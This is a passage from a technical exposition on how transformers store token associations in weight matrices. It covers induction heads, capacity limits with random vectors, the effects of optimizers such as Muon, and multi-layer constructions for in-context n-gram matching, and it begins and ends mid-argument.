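where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the pair. If the $u_i$ are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1) and the $v_j$ are too, then $v_j^\top W u_i$ is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) uses the same sum for factual knowledge, with the vector for a fact's subject recalling the vector for its object.

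For example, take two pairs of strength 1. The first is $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the second is $u_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$ with $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their memory is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & 0.64 \\ 0.36 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.48 & 0.36 \\ 0.64 & -0.48 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix swaps the two coordinates of a vector, so it turns $u_1$ into $v_1$ and $u_2$ into $v_2$, as it should.

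But we can't tell from the entries of the matrix which pairs were stored. Storing $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ with $(1, 0)$ gives the same result. With a full set of perpendicular vectors on each side, any square matrix can be written in this form for some choice of strengths. Calling a weight matrix an associative memory is therefore informative only if most of the strengths are close to zero and the large ones belong to meaningful pairs.

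### Random vectors

A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular vectors. Most of Bietti and colleagues' experiments use 128 dimensions, 65 characters and 256 positions. Each character needs an embedding and an output vector, and the read-out scores a character by comparing its output vector with the final vector. Together with the position vectors, that makes 386, so they cannot all be perpendicular.

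They therefore choose the vectors at random, drawing each coordinate from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$, so each vector has length close to 1. The inner product of two different vectors is a sum of $d$ terms of size about $1/d$ with random signs. These mostly cancel, so the inner product is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.09 at $d = 128$.

Recall is then only approximate. With two pairs, multiplying the matrix by $u_1$ gives roughly $v_1 \pm 0.09\,v_2$, and each further pair adds a little noise. With 65 pairs of strength 1 in 128 dimensions, the right output vector scores about 1 and a wrong one typically about $\pm 0.14$, so the right one usually still scores highest. With enough pairs, the noise would make recall unreliable.

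### Three memories that do induction

Bietti and colleagues' synthetic text follows the character statistics of Shakespeare, except after a few trigger characters. The character that follows each trigger is chosen at random for each sequence and stays the same throughout it, so predicting it requires induction.

Their simplified network has two layers with one head each, and it uses every vector directly as a query. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then $x_i^\top M x_j$, which is the test for a stored pair. Write $E_k$ for the embedding of token $k$, $U_k$ for its output vector and $p_t$ for the vector of position $t$. The values in the two layers pass through random matrices $R_1$ and $R_2$, which never change. Three memories are enough for induction:

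$$M_1 = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad M_2 = \sum_{k \in Q} E_k\, (R_1 E_k)^\top, \qquad M_3 = \sum_{k} U_k\, (R_2 E_k)^\top.$$

- $M_1$ pairs each position with the one before it, which gives a previous-token head.
- $M_2$ pairs each token in the set $Q$ of possible triggers with the copy of it that the first layer makes.
- $M_3$ pairs the second layer's copy of each token with that token's output vector.

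Bietti and colleagues call multiplication by $R_1$ or $R_2$ remapping. A random matrix whose entries have variance $1/d$ roughly preserves a vector's length but changes its direction, so the inner product of $x$ and $R_1x$ is again only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. It also keeps different tokens nearly perpendicular to each other. Remapping therefore serves the same purpose as the separate blocks. Position 3 can hold both a B and a remapped A, and the network can distinguish the current token from the other one. Networks normally start training with random matrices, so they have such remappings from the start.

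Consider the text D A B C A. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are multiplied by a large number, so that attention is sharp, these are the vectors after the first layer:

| Position | Current token and position | Copied from the previous position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $E_D + p_1$ | (copies itself) $R_1E_D + R_1p_1$ |
| 2 | $E_A + p_2$ | $R_1E_D + R_1p_1$ |
| 3 | $E_B + p_3$ | $R_1E_A + R_1p_2$ |
| 4 | $E_C + p_4$ | $R_1E_B + R_1p_3$ |
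| 5 | $E_A + p_5$ | $R_1E_C + R_1p_4$ |

In the second layer, the query at position 5 contains $E_A$, which $M_2$ pairs with $R_1E_A$. Only position 3 holds that vector, so the head attends there. $R_2$ remaps everything at position 3 to form the value. $M_3$ stores a pair for only one of the value's four parts, $R_2E_B$, which it maps to $U_B$. The read-out then gives B the highest score.

Because position 1 copies itself, this network needs a start token for texts that begin with A, just as the one-hot construction does.

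The one-hot construction works for every token because it compares tokens directly, whereas $M_2$ works only for the tokens in $Q$. When Bietti and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on text with the same triggers in every sequence, its induction head was active only for those triggers. When the triggers varied between sequences, the head was active for every repeated token. This fits the idea that the attention layer stores a list of tokens.

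An alternative to such a list is to set $M_2 = R_1^\top$. This would match any repeated token, even one that never appeared in training, because $R_1$ roughly preserves inner products, so the score would be close to the inner product of the two tokens' embeddings.

### Sums and sets

The vector at position 3 is a sum of four parts, and $M_3$ acts on each part separately because matrix multiplication is linear: $W(x + y) = Wx + Wy$. A memory can therefore respond to the one relevant part and return almost nothing for the rest. In the same way, $M_1$ returns almost nothing for tokens, and $M_2$ returns almost nothing for positions.

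The drawback is that a linear memory cannot store an output for a set of tokens separately from the outputs for its members. The sum of A and B recalls whatever A recalls plus whatever B recalls, which is sometimes but not always enough to pick the right output. Suppose the pairs {A, B} and {C, D} should recall X, while {A, C} and {B, D} should recall Y. Let $s_A$ be how much more A adds to the score of X than to that of Y, and define $s_B$, $s_C$ and $s_D$ in the same way. The first two requirements imply that $s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D$ is positive, and the last two imply that it is negative, so no linear memory can meet all four.

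A feed-forward layer with a nonlinear step can tell apart sets that share a token. Bietti and colleagues suggest giving it a detector for each set, with a threshold below which the detector outputs zero. If the vectors for A, B and C are perpendicular, the input for A with B, scaled to length 1, has an inner product of 1 with its own detector and 0.5 with the detector for A with C, so a threshold of 0.75 separates the two sets. The threshold would also remove most of the noise from random vectors. They leave open whether training would produce detectors like these.

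### Ordinary next-token statistics

Most predictions in the synthetic text depend only on the current character. These are bigram statistics, which give the probability $\pi(j \mid i)$ that token $j$ follows token $i$ in the training text as a whole. Bietti and colleagues' construction stores them in a linear feed-forward layer after the second attention layer:

$$W_F = \sum_{i,j} \log \pi(j \mid i)\; U_j E_i^\top.$$

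If the current token is A, the layer sums the output vectors of all tokens, weighting each by the logarithm of that token's probability of following A. The read-out recovers these logarithms as scores, and softmax turns them back into probabilities. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives a similar table as the leading term of a transformer's output matrix. This explains why models predict much like a bigram table early in training.

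*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) builds the same table from an ordinary feed-forward layer, which has two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Each row of the first matrix detects one token, and the matching column of the second holds the log-probabilities of that token's successors. The layer thus works as a key-value memory, as earlier research had described the feed-forward layers of language models.

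The bigram table and the induction head both add scores to the same vector, so they can compete. Wang and Sato work out the total for the case where attention is sharp. If the current token is $q$ and the text contains $f(v)$ earlier occurrences of $q$ followed by $v$, the score of $v$ is approximately

$$\log \pi(v \mid q) + \tau\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the pairs in $M_3$. (A text that begins with $q$ needs a small correction for the false match at position 1.) The fraction is the conditional 1-gram, as in the one-hot construction.

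In the earlier example D A B C A, if C follows A 90 percent of the time in the training text and B follows A 1 percent of the time, the bigram scores are about $-0.1$ for C and $-4.6$ for B. The induction head adds $\tau$ to B's score, so the network predicts B only if $\tau$ is above 4.5. With all pairs at strength 1, as in the formulas above, the induction head finds the right token but the network still predicts C.

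If a pair never occurs in the training text, no finite $\tau$ could overcome its log probability, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Wang and Sato replace zero probabilities with a small positive number. If that number is one in a million, $\tau$ must be about 13.7 for B to beat C.

The formula also predicts that the induction head has less influence when different tokens have followed A in the context. With $\tau = 6$, a single successor of A gets the full 6, which exceeds the bigram table's lead of 4.5. Two equally frequent successors get 3 each, so both lose to C if each has a probability of 1 percent in the training text.

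Wang and Sato tested this on a two-layer model trained on pairs of capitals and countries. Their prompts repeated a capital with one unfamiliar partner, then with another, and ended with the capital alone. The model predicted the first partner more often as that partner's share of the repetitions rose, and the preference switched when the two were about equally frequent. Answers from the training statistics were more common at that point, as the formula predicts. They were also more common when nearly all the repetitions had the same partner. Wang and Sato explain this by assuming that the model stores different probabilities for the two partners, but the formula does not determine those probabilities.

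### Choosing between the two predictions

If the triggers are always the same, leaving them out of $W_F$ is enough to avoid the conflict. If they vary, the network has to determine from the text whether the current token is a trigger.

The token an induction head retrieves is evidence about whether the token before it is a trigger. In the version of the synthetic text where each trigger's successor is equally likely to be any of the 65 characters, a trigger A has B as its successor with probability $1/65$. If A is not a trigger, B follows it with probability $\pi(B \mid A)$. Seeing A B once therefore multiplies the odds that A is a trigger by about 15 if $\pi(B \mid A)$ is 0.001, and divides them by about 20 if it is 0.3. A network should therefore give more weight to the induction head's output when the retrieved token rarely follows A under $\pi$.

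Bietti and colleagues observed roughly this pattern in their trained model, whose output often followed the induction head but tended to follow the bigram table when the retrieved token was among the table's top predictions. The sum of scores doesn't produce this behaviour, because the induction head adds the same $\tau$ whether its token is common or rare. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the trained feed-forward matrix also uses the induction head's output, in which case the matrix stores more than bigram statistics.

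### Storing positions or tokens

$M_1$ has a separate pair for each position, so a previous-token head can be reliable early in a text and unreliable later. Wang and Sato note that in a simplified model of training, the strength of the pair for position $t$ contains a factor of $1/t$. They trained a network of this kind on 256-token texts, and it lacked most of the pairs for positions after 128.

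They use a relative positional encoding instead, in which the key one step back from the query gets the vector $r_{-1}$. The first memory becomes

$$M_1' = \sum_{k \in Q} E_k\, r_{-1}^\top,$$

which pairs each token with "one step back". The same pair now works at every position. After training, this network had stored over 90 percent of the pairs it needed.

The difference matters most for texts longer than those in training. Wang and Sato trained both networks on texts of 128 tokens and tested them on texts of 256. With absolute positions, the attention score for the previous token fell from 0.55 over the first 128 positions to 0.20 over all 256, while with relative positions it fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. Accuracy fell from 82.8 to 79.3 percent with absolute positions and rose from 87.3 to 89.7 percent with relative ones. The fall in accuracy is small partly because these averages include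 the first 128 positions. It is also small because a trigger usually first appears early in the text, and one correct record of it is enough for later matches, so the network with absolute positions is most likely to fail when a trigger first appears late.

Relative positions have their own weakness. $M_1'$ is a list of tokens, so a token that was not in training has no pair, and the head does not attend to the token before it. Wang and Sato point out that only the network with absolute positions can attend to the token before an unseen one. The one-hot construction avoids both this weakness and that of absolute positions, because its first-layer query is a constant.

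Wang and Sato also consider the case where every pair has strength 1. At position 100, the previous token gets a first-layer weight of $e/(99 + e)$, or about 2.7 percent, and the other 99 visible positions get about 1 percent each. Every vector after an A therefore contains a trace of that A, so the second layer can no longer match only the token right after the A.

As a result, the choice between two successors of A that each occur once depends on their positions. The later one contains traces of both As, but traces weaken as more tokens come before a position. If the first successor is at position 100, the second gets a higher score only if it appears by position 137. Strong pairs remove this effect, so only the share of each successor matters.

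Wang and Sato also build an induction network without positional encoding. It has three layers, and the first recovers the position numbers. That is one more layer than necessary, since the counting construction uses only two.

### What the simplified model leaves out

Bietti and colleagues can name the pairs in each matrix largely because they froze much of the network. The embeddings, output vectors, position vectors, $R_1$ and $R_2$ all keep their random starting values, so they know in advance which vectors to test. In a language model, training changes all of these together, and related words can end up with similar embeddings, which makes the vectors less perpendicular than random ones. Wang and Sato simplify further by treating different vectors as exactly perpendicular in their formulas, which leaves out the noise.

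Some of these simplifications seem to matter little. Real heads compute scores from a product of two smaller matrices instead of a single square one. Bietti and colleagues show that such a product can store the same pairs if the head has enough dimensions. For a head with 64 dimensions, the typical overlap between vectors rises to $1/\sqrt{64}$, or about 0.13. They also trained a version that had no frozen weights and included a nonlinear feed-forward layer and layer normalization, and found similar pairs in its matrices.

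Adding heads made the matrices harder to read. In a two-layer model with four heads per layer, most of the attention to previous tokens came from one first-layer head, but several second-layer heads shared the induction step. No single matrix then serves as $M_2$, and how the heads divide the work can vary between training runs. To find out which heads matter, researchers have to alter the network's internal vectors and measure how its predictions change.

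## How many token pairs a weight matrix can hold

In Bietti and colleagues' experiments, the vocabulary of 65 characters was smaller than the model's 128 dimensions. A language model usually has tens of thousands of tokens and at most a few tens of thousands of dimensions, so a matrix that stores token pairs may have to hold many more pairs than it has rows. Random vectors make this possible, up to a limit that depends on how the stored pairs interfere.

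### Interference

Suppose a memory holds $N$ pairs of strength 1,

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N} v_k u_k^\top,$$

and uses random vectors like those of Bietti and colleagues. If the input is $u_i$, the score of output $v_j$ is

$$v_j^\top W u_i = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \langle v_j, v_k\rangle \langle u_k, u_i\rangle.$$

For the correct output, $j = i$, the term with $k = i$ is a product of two squared lengths, which is about 1. Every other term is a product of two overlaps of size $1/\sqrt d$, so its size is about $1/d$, and its sign is random. About $N$ such terms add up to noise of size $\sqrt N/d$.

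A wrong output gets the same noise plus two larger terms. The term with $k = i$ is close to $\langle v_j, v_i\rangle$ and the term with $k = j$ is close to $\langle u_j, u_i\rangle$, and both are about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. The typical size of a wrong score is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{d^2} + \frac{2}{d}}.$$

With $N = 65$ and $d = 128$, the first part gives 0.063 and the second 0.125, which combine to give the 0.14 stated earlier. The largest of the 64 wrong scores is typically about 0.33, while the right score is about 1, give or take 0.19. At this size, most of the noise comes from the two single overlaps. The other pairs contribute more than these overlaps only when $N$ exceeds $2d$, which is 256 here.

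### The capacity threshold

For large $N$, the noise is close to Gaussian with size $\sqrt N/d$, and the largest of $N$ such numbers is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times that size. The right output of a typical input wins as long as this is below 1, or

$$d^2 > 2N\ln N.$$

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the exact limit for random vectors. With high probability, some matrix gives every input's correct output the highest score if $d^2/(N\ln N)$ stays above 2, and no matrix does if it stays below 2.

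The plain sum of outer products needs $d^2 > 8N\ln N$ because it must work even for the inputs with the most noise. When $d^2 = 8N\ln N$, the noise reaches one half about once in $N$ draws. The correct score then falls to one half for about one of the $N$ inputs, and about one of that input's $N$ competing scores rises to one half.

Barnfield and colleagues close the gap between 8 and 2 by storing all the pairs in most of the coordinates, finding the few inputs that fail or nearly fail, and storing those again in a small reserved block. To prove impossibility below the threshold, they note that a successful $W$ must have a positive inner product with every matrix $(v_i - v_j)u_i^\top$. They then find positive multiples of these matrices that add up to zero, which rules out any such $W$.

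In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently reached the same threshold using a statistical physics calculation on a simplified version of the problem, in which each input has its own set of competitors. Near the limit, the best matrix puts each correct score just above the largest wrong score expected by chance, with little variation between inputs. With the plain sum, correct scores vary widely, so some are higher than necessary and others are too low.

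The formulas give these approximate capacities:

| Dimensions | Perpendicular vectors | Random vectors, plain sum | Random vectors, best matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 350 | 1,160 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 13,800 | 48,600 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 174,000 | 628,000 |

The row for 128 dimensions is the least reliable. The formulas leave out the single overlaps, which are still large there, so the plain sum holds fewer pairs than predicted. For the best matrix, the formula predicts too few pairs. Giorlandino and colleagues' trained matrices held more, and Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise 1,160 to about 1,800.

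A similar penalty appears in recurrent layers. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses a signal-to-noise ratio minus $\sqrt{2\ln V}$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, to estimate the probability that a simplified Mamba layer recalls the right token.

### Narrow heads

Attention heads build their matrices from two thinner ones, which limits the rank (the number of independent directions a matrix can use). *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) had already shown that a matrix of rank $m$ can store $N$ one-to-one pairs of random unit vectors if $md$ exceeds $N$ times a power of $\log N$. At full rank, where $m = d$, the matrix can store $d^2$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors.

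Giorlandino and colleagues calculate the constant. The limit on $N\ln N/d^2$ is 0.50 at full rank and falls only to 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at a quarter. For a head with 64 dimensions in a network of width 768, their formula gives about 0.135, or roughly 8,700 pairs. An unrestricted matrix of the same width can hold roughly 28,700 pairs but has six times as many weights. They prove that low-rank matrices can reach these limits, but whether they can exceed them is still open except in the simplified version.

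### When many inputs share an output

All of these results assume that each input has its own output. If several inputs share an output, capacity can fall from about $d^2$ to about $d$.

The reason is the term with $k = j$. In the one-to-one case, a wrong output gets one overlap of size $1/\sqrt d$ from the input paired with it. If 1,000 inputs share five outputs, each wrong output gets about 200 such overlaps, which add up to noise of size $\sqrt{200/d}$. In 128 dimensions the noise is 1.25, larger than the signal. With 1,000 different outputs it would be about 0.28.

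A better matrix doesn't help much when there are few outputs. With two outputs, the choice between them depends only on the $d$-dimensional vector $(v_1 - v_2)^\top W$, which can separate at most about $2d$ random inputs into two arbitrary groups.

Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, study this case for inputs whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The $i$-th most common input has probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, and the error is the probability of recalling a wrong output. Storing the roughly $d$ most common pairs with equal strength gives an error of about $d^{-(\alpha-1)}$, up to logarithms, so doubling the width $d$ roughly halves the error when $\alpha = 2$. No other choice of strengths guarantees a better rate for every assignment of outputs.

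Most of the memories in the induction construction are one-to-one, but the relative-position memory of Wang and Sato pairs every token with the same vector for "one step back". The score of that pair for a token $A$ is $\langle E_A, \sum_k E_k\rangle$. With 65 random vectors in 128 dimensions, this score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so around 8 percent of the tokens would score below zero and turn attention away from the previous position. At this size, training could avoid the problem by finding a better vector than the plain sum.

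### The width of an induction circuit

With perpendicular vectors, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs 50,000 dimensions for the current token alone. With random vectors, the memory $M_3$, which turns the retrieved token into an output, needs about 2,080 dimensions as a plain sum and about 1,040 as the best matrix. However, the vector that the second layer retrieves has four parts, and only one is relevant. The other three each add about as much noise as the relevant part, so the total noise doubles and the plain sum needs about 4,160 dimensions.

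These widths apply when the output vectors are unrelated to the embeddings, as in Bietti and colleagues' frozen network. But induction only has to copy a token. If each token's output vector is the same as its embedding, the identity matrix can serve as $M_3$, and a wrong token's score is its overlap with the right one. Among 50,000 random unit vectors in 128 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.5. The required width then grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size instead of roughly its square root. The irrelevant parts of the vector still add noise, but a few hundred dimensions are enough despite it.

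A weight matrix has to hold more information to store random token pairs than to copy tokens. Nichani and colleagues prove that storing a random output for each of $N$ inputs, with $M$ possible outputs, takes at least $N\log_2 M$ bits, however the memory works. With 50,000 inputs and 50,000 possible outputs, that is about 780,000 bits. Copying doesn't require a list of pairs, because the same rule works for every token.

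The constant-width construction of Sanford and colleagues relies on this too. It compares token numbers by a formula, so it never has to store arbitrary pairs. It does still have to tell the tokens apart, which takes at least $\log_2 50{,}000$, or 15.6, bits per token. A network can spread those bits over many coordinates or put them into a few precise ones:

| Code for 50,000 tokens | Coordinates | Bits per coordinate | Gap between the right score and the next |
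|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 50,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Random signs, scaled to length 1 | 128 | 1 | about 0.5 |
| Points on a circle | 2 | about 27 or more | 0.000000008 |

The circle saves width, but its tiny gap again calls for high precision and very large scores.

Lists of arbitrary pairs can also be stored in fewer weights if each weight has more bits. Nichani and colleagues show that the plain sum still works when each weight is rounded to a number of bits that grows only as a power of $\log N$. They also cite networks that memorize $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt N$ weights, but each weight then needs about $\sqrt N$ bits, so the total number of bits is no smaller. They describe such networks as impossible to learn at low precision.

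### Recall through a softmax

So far, recall has meant that the right output has the highest score. The probability that softmax gives this output also depends on how far its score is above the others and on how many others there are. In the memory with 65 pairs, the right output has a score of 1 and the others have scores near 0, but softmax gives the right output a probability of only about 4 percent. Multiplying all scores by 10 raises this to about 99 percent.

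Attention divides its weight among positions, so a small error in one token's score can count many times if that token is repeated. In the one-hot construction, a multiplier of 11.5 was enough to give the match 99 percent of the weight among 1,000 positions. With that multiplier, if wrong tokens score about $\pm 0.14$ instead of 0, the match gets about 96 percent in a mixed text. If every other position holds the one token that happens to score 0.33, the match gets only 69 percent. The match still has the largest score in both cases, but the head returns a mixture of the match and the other positions.

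A larger multiplier fixes this, and the smaller the gap, the larger it must be. In the last case the gap is 0.67 instead of 1, so the multiplier must rise from 11.5 to about 17. As a memory fills up, the gap shrinks towards zero and the required multiplier grows without limit. Barnfield and colleagues use this growth to locate the threshold in experiments. They train matrices with softmax on more and more pairs and look for the load at which the weights are largest.

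The $d^2$ limit applies to pairs that share one weight matrix. It does not limit how many positions a head can search, because attention keeps a separate key for each position. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) studies this kind of softmax recall, where the signal from one stored vector competes with the combined noise of the others. With the usual scaling of scores by $1/\sqrt d$ and vectors of squared length $d$, the number of vectors that softmax recall can handle grows like $e^{\sqrt d}$. For a 64-dimensional head this is about 3,000, and larger scores raise it further.

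### How optimizers fill the memory

Training does not store every pair with the same strength. The first gradient step on a large batch gives each pair a strength roughly proportional to its frequency, and the common pairs then drown out the rare ones. The most common pair has a strength of order 1, so its output gets a score of about $1/\sqrt d$ on every other input. The $i$-th pair, with strength $i^{-\alpha}$, stands out only if

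$$i^{-\alpha} > d^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad i < d^{1/(2\alpha)}.$$

Cabannes and colleagues prove the corresponding error rate, $d^{-(\alpha-1)/(2\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 2$ this is $d^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times the width. Later steps improve on this rate because a pair the network already predicts well produces a smaller update. Cabannes and colleagues also found that large steps help store rare pairs but risk erasing older ones when the memory is small.

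The optimizer Muon evens out the strengths directly. Any matrix is a sum of outer products of perpendicular unit vectors, with each product scaled by a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the singular values of the gradient matrix to approximately 1. If the stored vectors were perpendicular, a single step would store common and rare pairs equally well.

Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* that, with random vectors, one Muon step stores about the $d^{1+1/(2\alpha)}$ most common pairs, while one step of ordinary gradient descent stores about $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, Muon stores about 10,000 pairs and gradient descent about 10, ignoring logarithmic factors. They note that earlier analyses of Muon on this task assumed perpendicular vectors, so those analyses could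 not cover more than $d$ pairs.

Muon's advantage over gradient descent depends on large batches and is greatest early in training. When batches are small, both methods store only the pairs that appear often enough in a batch. In a simplified model of the updates, both approach the limit of about $d^2$ pairs over many steps. With $\alpha = 1.5$, gradient descent takes four steps to store as many pairs as Muon stores in one, and from then on the two improve at the same rate. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) also derives better scaling for Muon than for gradient descent in a noisy version of the task.

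In a language model, Muon's gain over Adam, the standard optimizer, depends on which matrices Muon trains. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* compares the two on a model with 160 million parameters. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices gave 3.89, while using it only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave 3.59.

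In the induction construction, $M_1$ and $M_2$ belong to the query and key matrices, and $M_3$ and the bigram table belong to the others. The result therefore suggests that Muon helps much more with storing what a token should predict than with learning where to attend. But the loss covers all kinds of prediction, so it doesn't show how many pairs either optimizer stored. A test of factual knowledge in the same work gives more direct evidence. Both optimizers learned the common facts well, and Muon learned the rare ones better.

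## Predicting from longer contexts: in-context n-grams

An induction head matches only the current token, which is often too little to predict the next one. If a letter mentions "an old friend" and "the old house", two different tokens have followed "old", but only "house" has followed "the old". A network that matches the last two tokens, or the last $k$, can use this longer context to predict "house". Matching more tokens takes more heads, more layers or more precise numbers, and several constructions reduce one of these by increasing another.

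### Markov order and the conditional k-gram

A random sequence has Markov order $k$ if the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. With two symbols, a sequence of order 2 has four possible contexts (A A, A B, B A and B B), and each context has its own probabilities for the next token. With $S$ symbols there are $S^k$ contexts.

In the setting that Rajaraman and colleagues study, every sequence has its own transition probabilities. For each context, they pick one distribution over the $S$ symbols, with all distributions equally likely. Training therefore cannot teach a network what usually follows A B, because the answer is different in each sequence. The only evidence is what followed A B earlier in the same sequence. The conditional $k$-gram summarizes this evidence. For a text $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n$, it gives token $x$ the probability

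$$\hat P_k(x) = \frac{\#\{i : \sigma_i = x,\ \sigma_{i-1} = \sigma_n,\ \ldots,\ \sigma_{i-k} = \sigma_{n-k+1}\}}{\#\{i : \sigma_{i-1} = \sigma_n,\ \ldots,\ \sigma_{i-k} = \sigma_{n-k+1}\}},$$

where $i$ runs from $k+1$ to $n$. The denominator counts the earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens, and the numerator counts how many of them came just before an $x$.

The text A B B A A B A A B B A B ends in A B, a pair that occurs three times earlier, followed by B, A and B. The conditional 2-gram is therefore 2/3 for B and 1/3 for A. The last token alone, B, occurs five times earlier, followed by B, A, A, B and A, so the conditional 1-gram makes A more likely instead, at 3/5. The final triple, B A B, does not occur earlier, so the conditional 3-gram is undefined.

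If the source has order 2, the three tokens after A B are independent draws from the same distribution, and their counts contain all the information in the text about it. Because all distributions were equally likely at the start, the best estimate adds 1 to each count. This is called Laplace smoothing, and it gives $(2+1)/(3+2) = 3/5$ for B instead of 2/3. The difference disappears as the counts grow, but long contexts have low counts. With two symbols and $k = 8$ there are 256 contexts, so a text of 1,000 tokens contains each one only about four times on average. The constructions below all compute the unsmoothed estimate.

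A small single layer cannot do this, whatever $k$ is. The lower bound for induction extends to this case if Bob writes each of his tokens $k$ times and ends the text with $k$ question marks. Alice's bit still follows the only match, and the layer's size must grow at least in proportion to $n/k$.

### One head for each token of context

The simplest construction extends the one-hot network for $k = 1$. Its first layer has $k$ heads, and head $j$ copies the token from $j$ positions back into a block of its own. Each position then holds its own token and the $k$ tokens before it. The second layer has one head, which compares the $k$ tokens before each position with the last $k$ tokens of the text. Its score is a number $\beta$ times the number of tokens that agree:

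$$\beta \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\sigma_{i-j} = \sigma_{n-j+1}].$$

A complete match scores $k\beta$, and every other position scores at most $(k-1)\beta$. For large $\beta$, the head spreads its weight evenly over the complete matches, and the average of the tokens at those positions is the conditional $k$-gram. Rajaraman and colleagues use the term "$k$-th-order induction head" for an attention layer whose score is highest exactly when all $k$ tokens agree.

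The gap between a complete match and a near miss is $\beta$ for every $k$, so a $\beta$ of 11.5 still gives a single match 99 percent of the weight among 1,000 positions. The drawback is that the construction needs many heads and wide vectors. A context of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 heads in the first layer, and the vectors need $(k+2)S + k + 1$ coordinates.

When no complete match exists, this network attends to the positions whose preceding $k$ tokens agree with the current context in the most places, wherever those places are. The usual fallback in n-gram models instead matches only the most recent tokens. In the 12-token example with $k = 3$, the current context is B A B. The context before position 6, B A A, agrees with it in two places, so it counts as much as A A B, although only A A B also ends in A B.

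### Doubling the window

A network with one head per layer can gather the same tokens in far fewer steps than $k$, because each head can copy everything an earlier position has already collected.

After the first layer, each position holds its own token and the previous one. The head in the second layer attends two positions back and copies the two tokens held there, so each position now holds four. The head in the third layer attends four positions back and copies four more, for a total of eight. For instance, position 8 first holds tokens 7 and 8. It then receives tokens 5 and 6 from position 6, and finally tokens 1 to 4 from position 4.

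In Rajaraman and colleagues' version, each head puts half its attention weight on its own position and half on the position it is copying from, so its output mixes the two. The residual stream already contains the part from the head's own position, so later matrices can subtract it. The last layer does the matching, as in the network with $k$ heads.

Before the matching layer, a position must hold $k+1$ tokens: its own, which may be the answer, and the $k$ before it. If $g$ layers gather tokens, they collect $2^g$, so the whole network needs

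$$L = \lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a context of 1,000 tokens this is 11.

The preprint and the NeurIPS version both give the number of layers as $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$, which is one too few because it omits the extra 1. For $k = 1$, that would mean a single layer with one head, $3S+2$ dimensions and $O(\log n)$ bits of precision, which the one-layer lower bound for induction rules out.

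The proof shows that $g$ layers collect $2^g$ tokens, but its last step mistakenly treats the next-to-last layer's output as if it already held twice as many. Adding one gathering layer repairs the construction without changing the stated width, and the depth still grows as $\log k$.

### Why attention alone needs this many layers

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a lower bound for attention-only networks, assuming that attention weights in every layer except the last depend on positions but not on tokens. Both constructions above satisfy this assumption because their early heads always attend a fixed number of steps back.

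Let $H_\ell$ be the number of heads in layer $\ell$, and let

$$R = (H_1+1)(H_2+1)\cdots(H_{L-1}+1).$$

By the theorem, the last layer cannot be a $k$-th-order induction head if $R \le k-2$. With one head per layer, $R = 2^{L-1}$, so for $k = 6$ the network needs at least four layers. The published formula for the doubling construction gives three layers, so it contradicts this theorem too.

The proof uses two symbols, $+1$ and $-1$. Because the early attention weights are fixed, each head returns a fixed weighted sum. After one layer, the vector at a position depends on the text only through its own token and $H_1$ sums, which makes $H_1 + 1$ numbers, however many coordinates the vector has. Each head in the next layer adds a fixed weighted sum of each of these numbers, so the count grows by a factor of $H_2 + 1$. Before the last layer, it is at most $R$.

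The rest of the argument can be tightened a little, and the result then matches the constructions exactly. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ be the last $k$ tokens of the text, and let $y_1, \ldots, y_k$ be the $k$ tokens before some much earlier position. The key at that position cannot depend on the $x_j$, because they come later. The score is therefore

$$c_1(y)\,x_1 + \cdots + c_k(y)\,x_k + (\text{terms without } x),$$

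where the coefficients $c_j(y)$ are linear in $y$ apart from a constant. For the score to be highest exactly when $x = y$, each $c_j(y)$ must have the same sign as $y_j$, and this must hold for every context $y$.

One of the $R$ numbers at the earlier position is its own token, which is not part of $y$. The coefficients can thus vary with $y$ in at most $R - 1$ independent directions. If $R - 1 < k$, there are numbers $w_1, \ldots, w_k$, not all zero, for which the sum

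$$w_1 c_1(y) + \cdots + w_k c_k(y)$$

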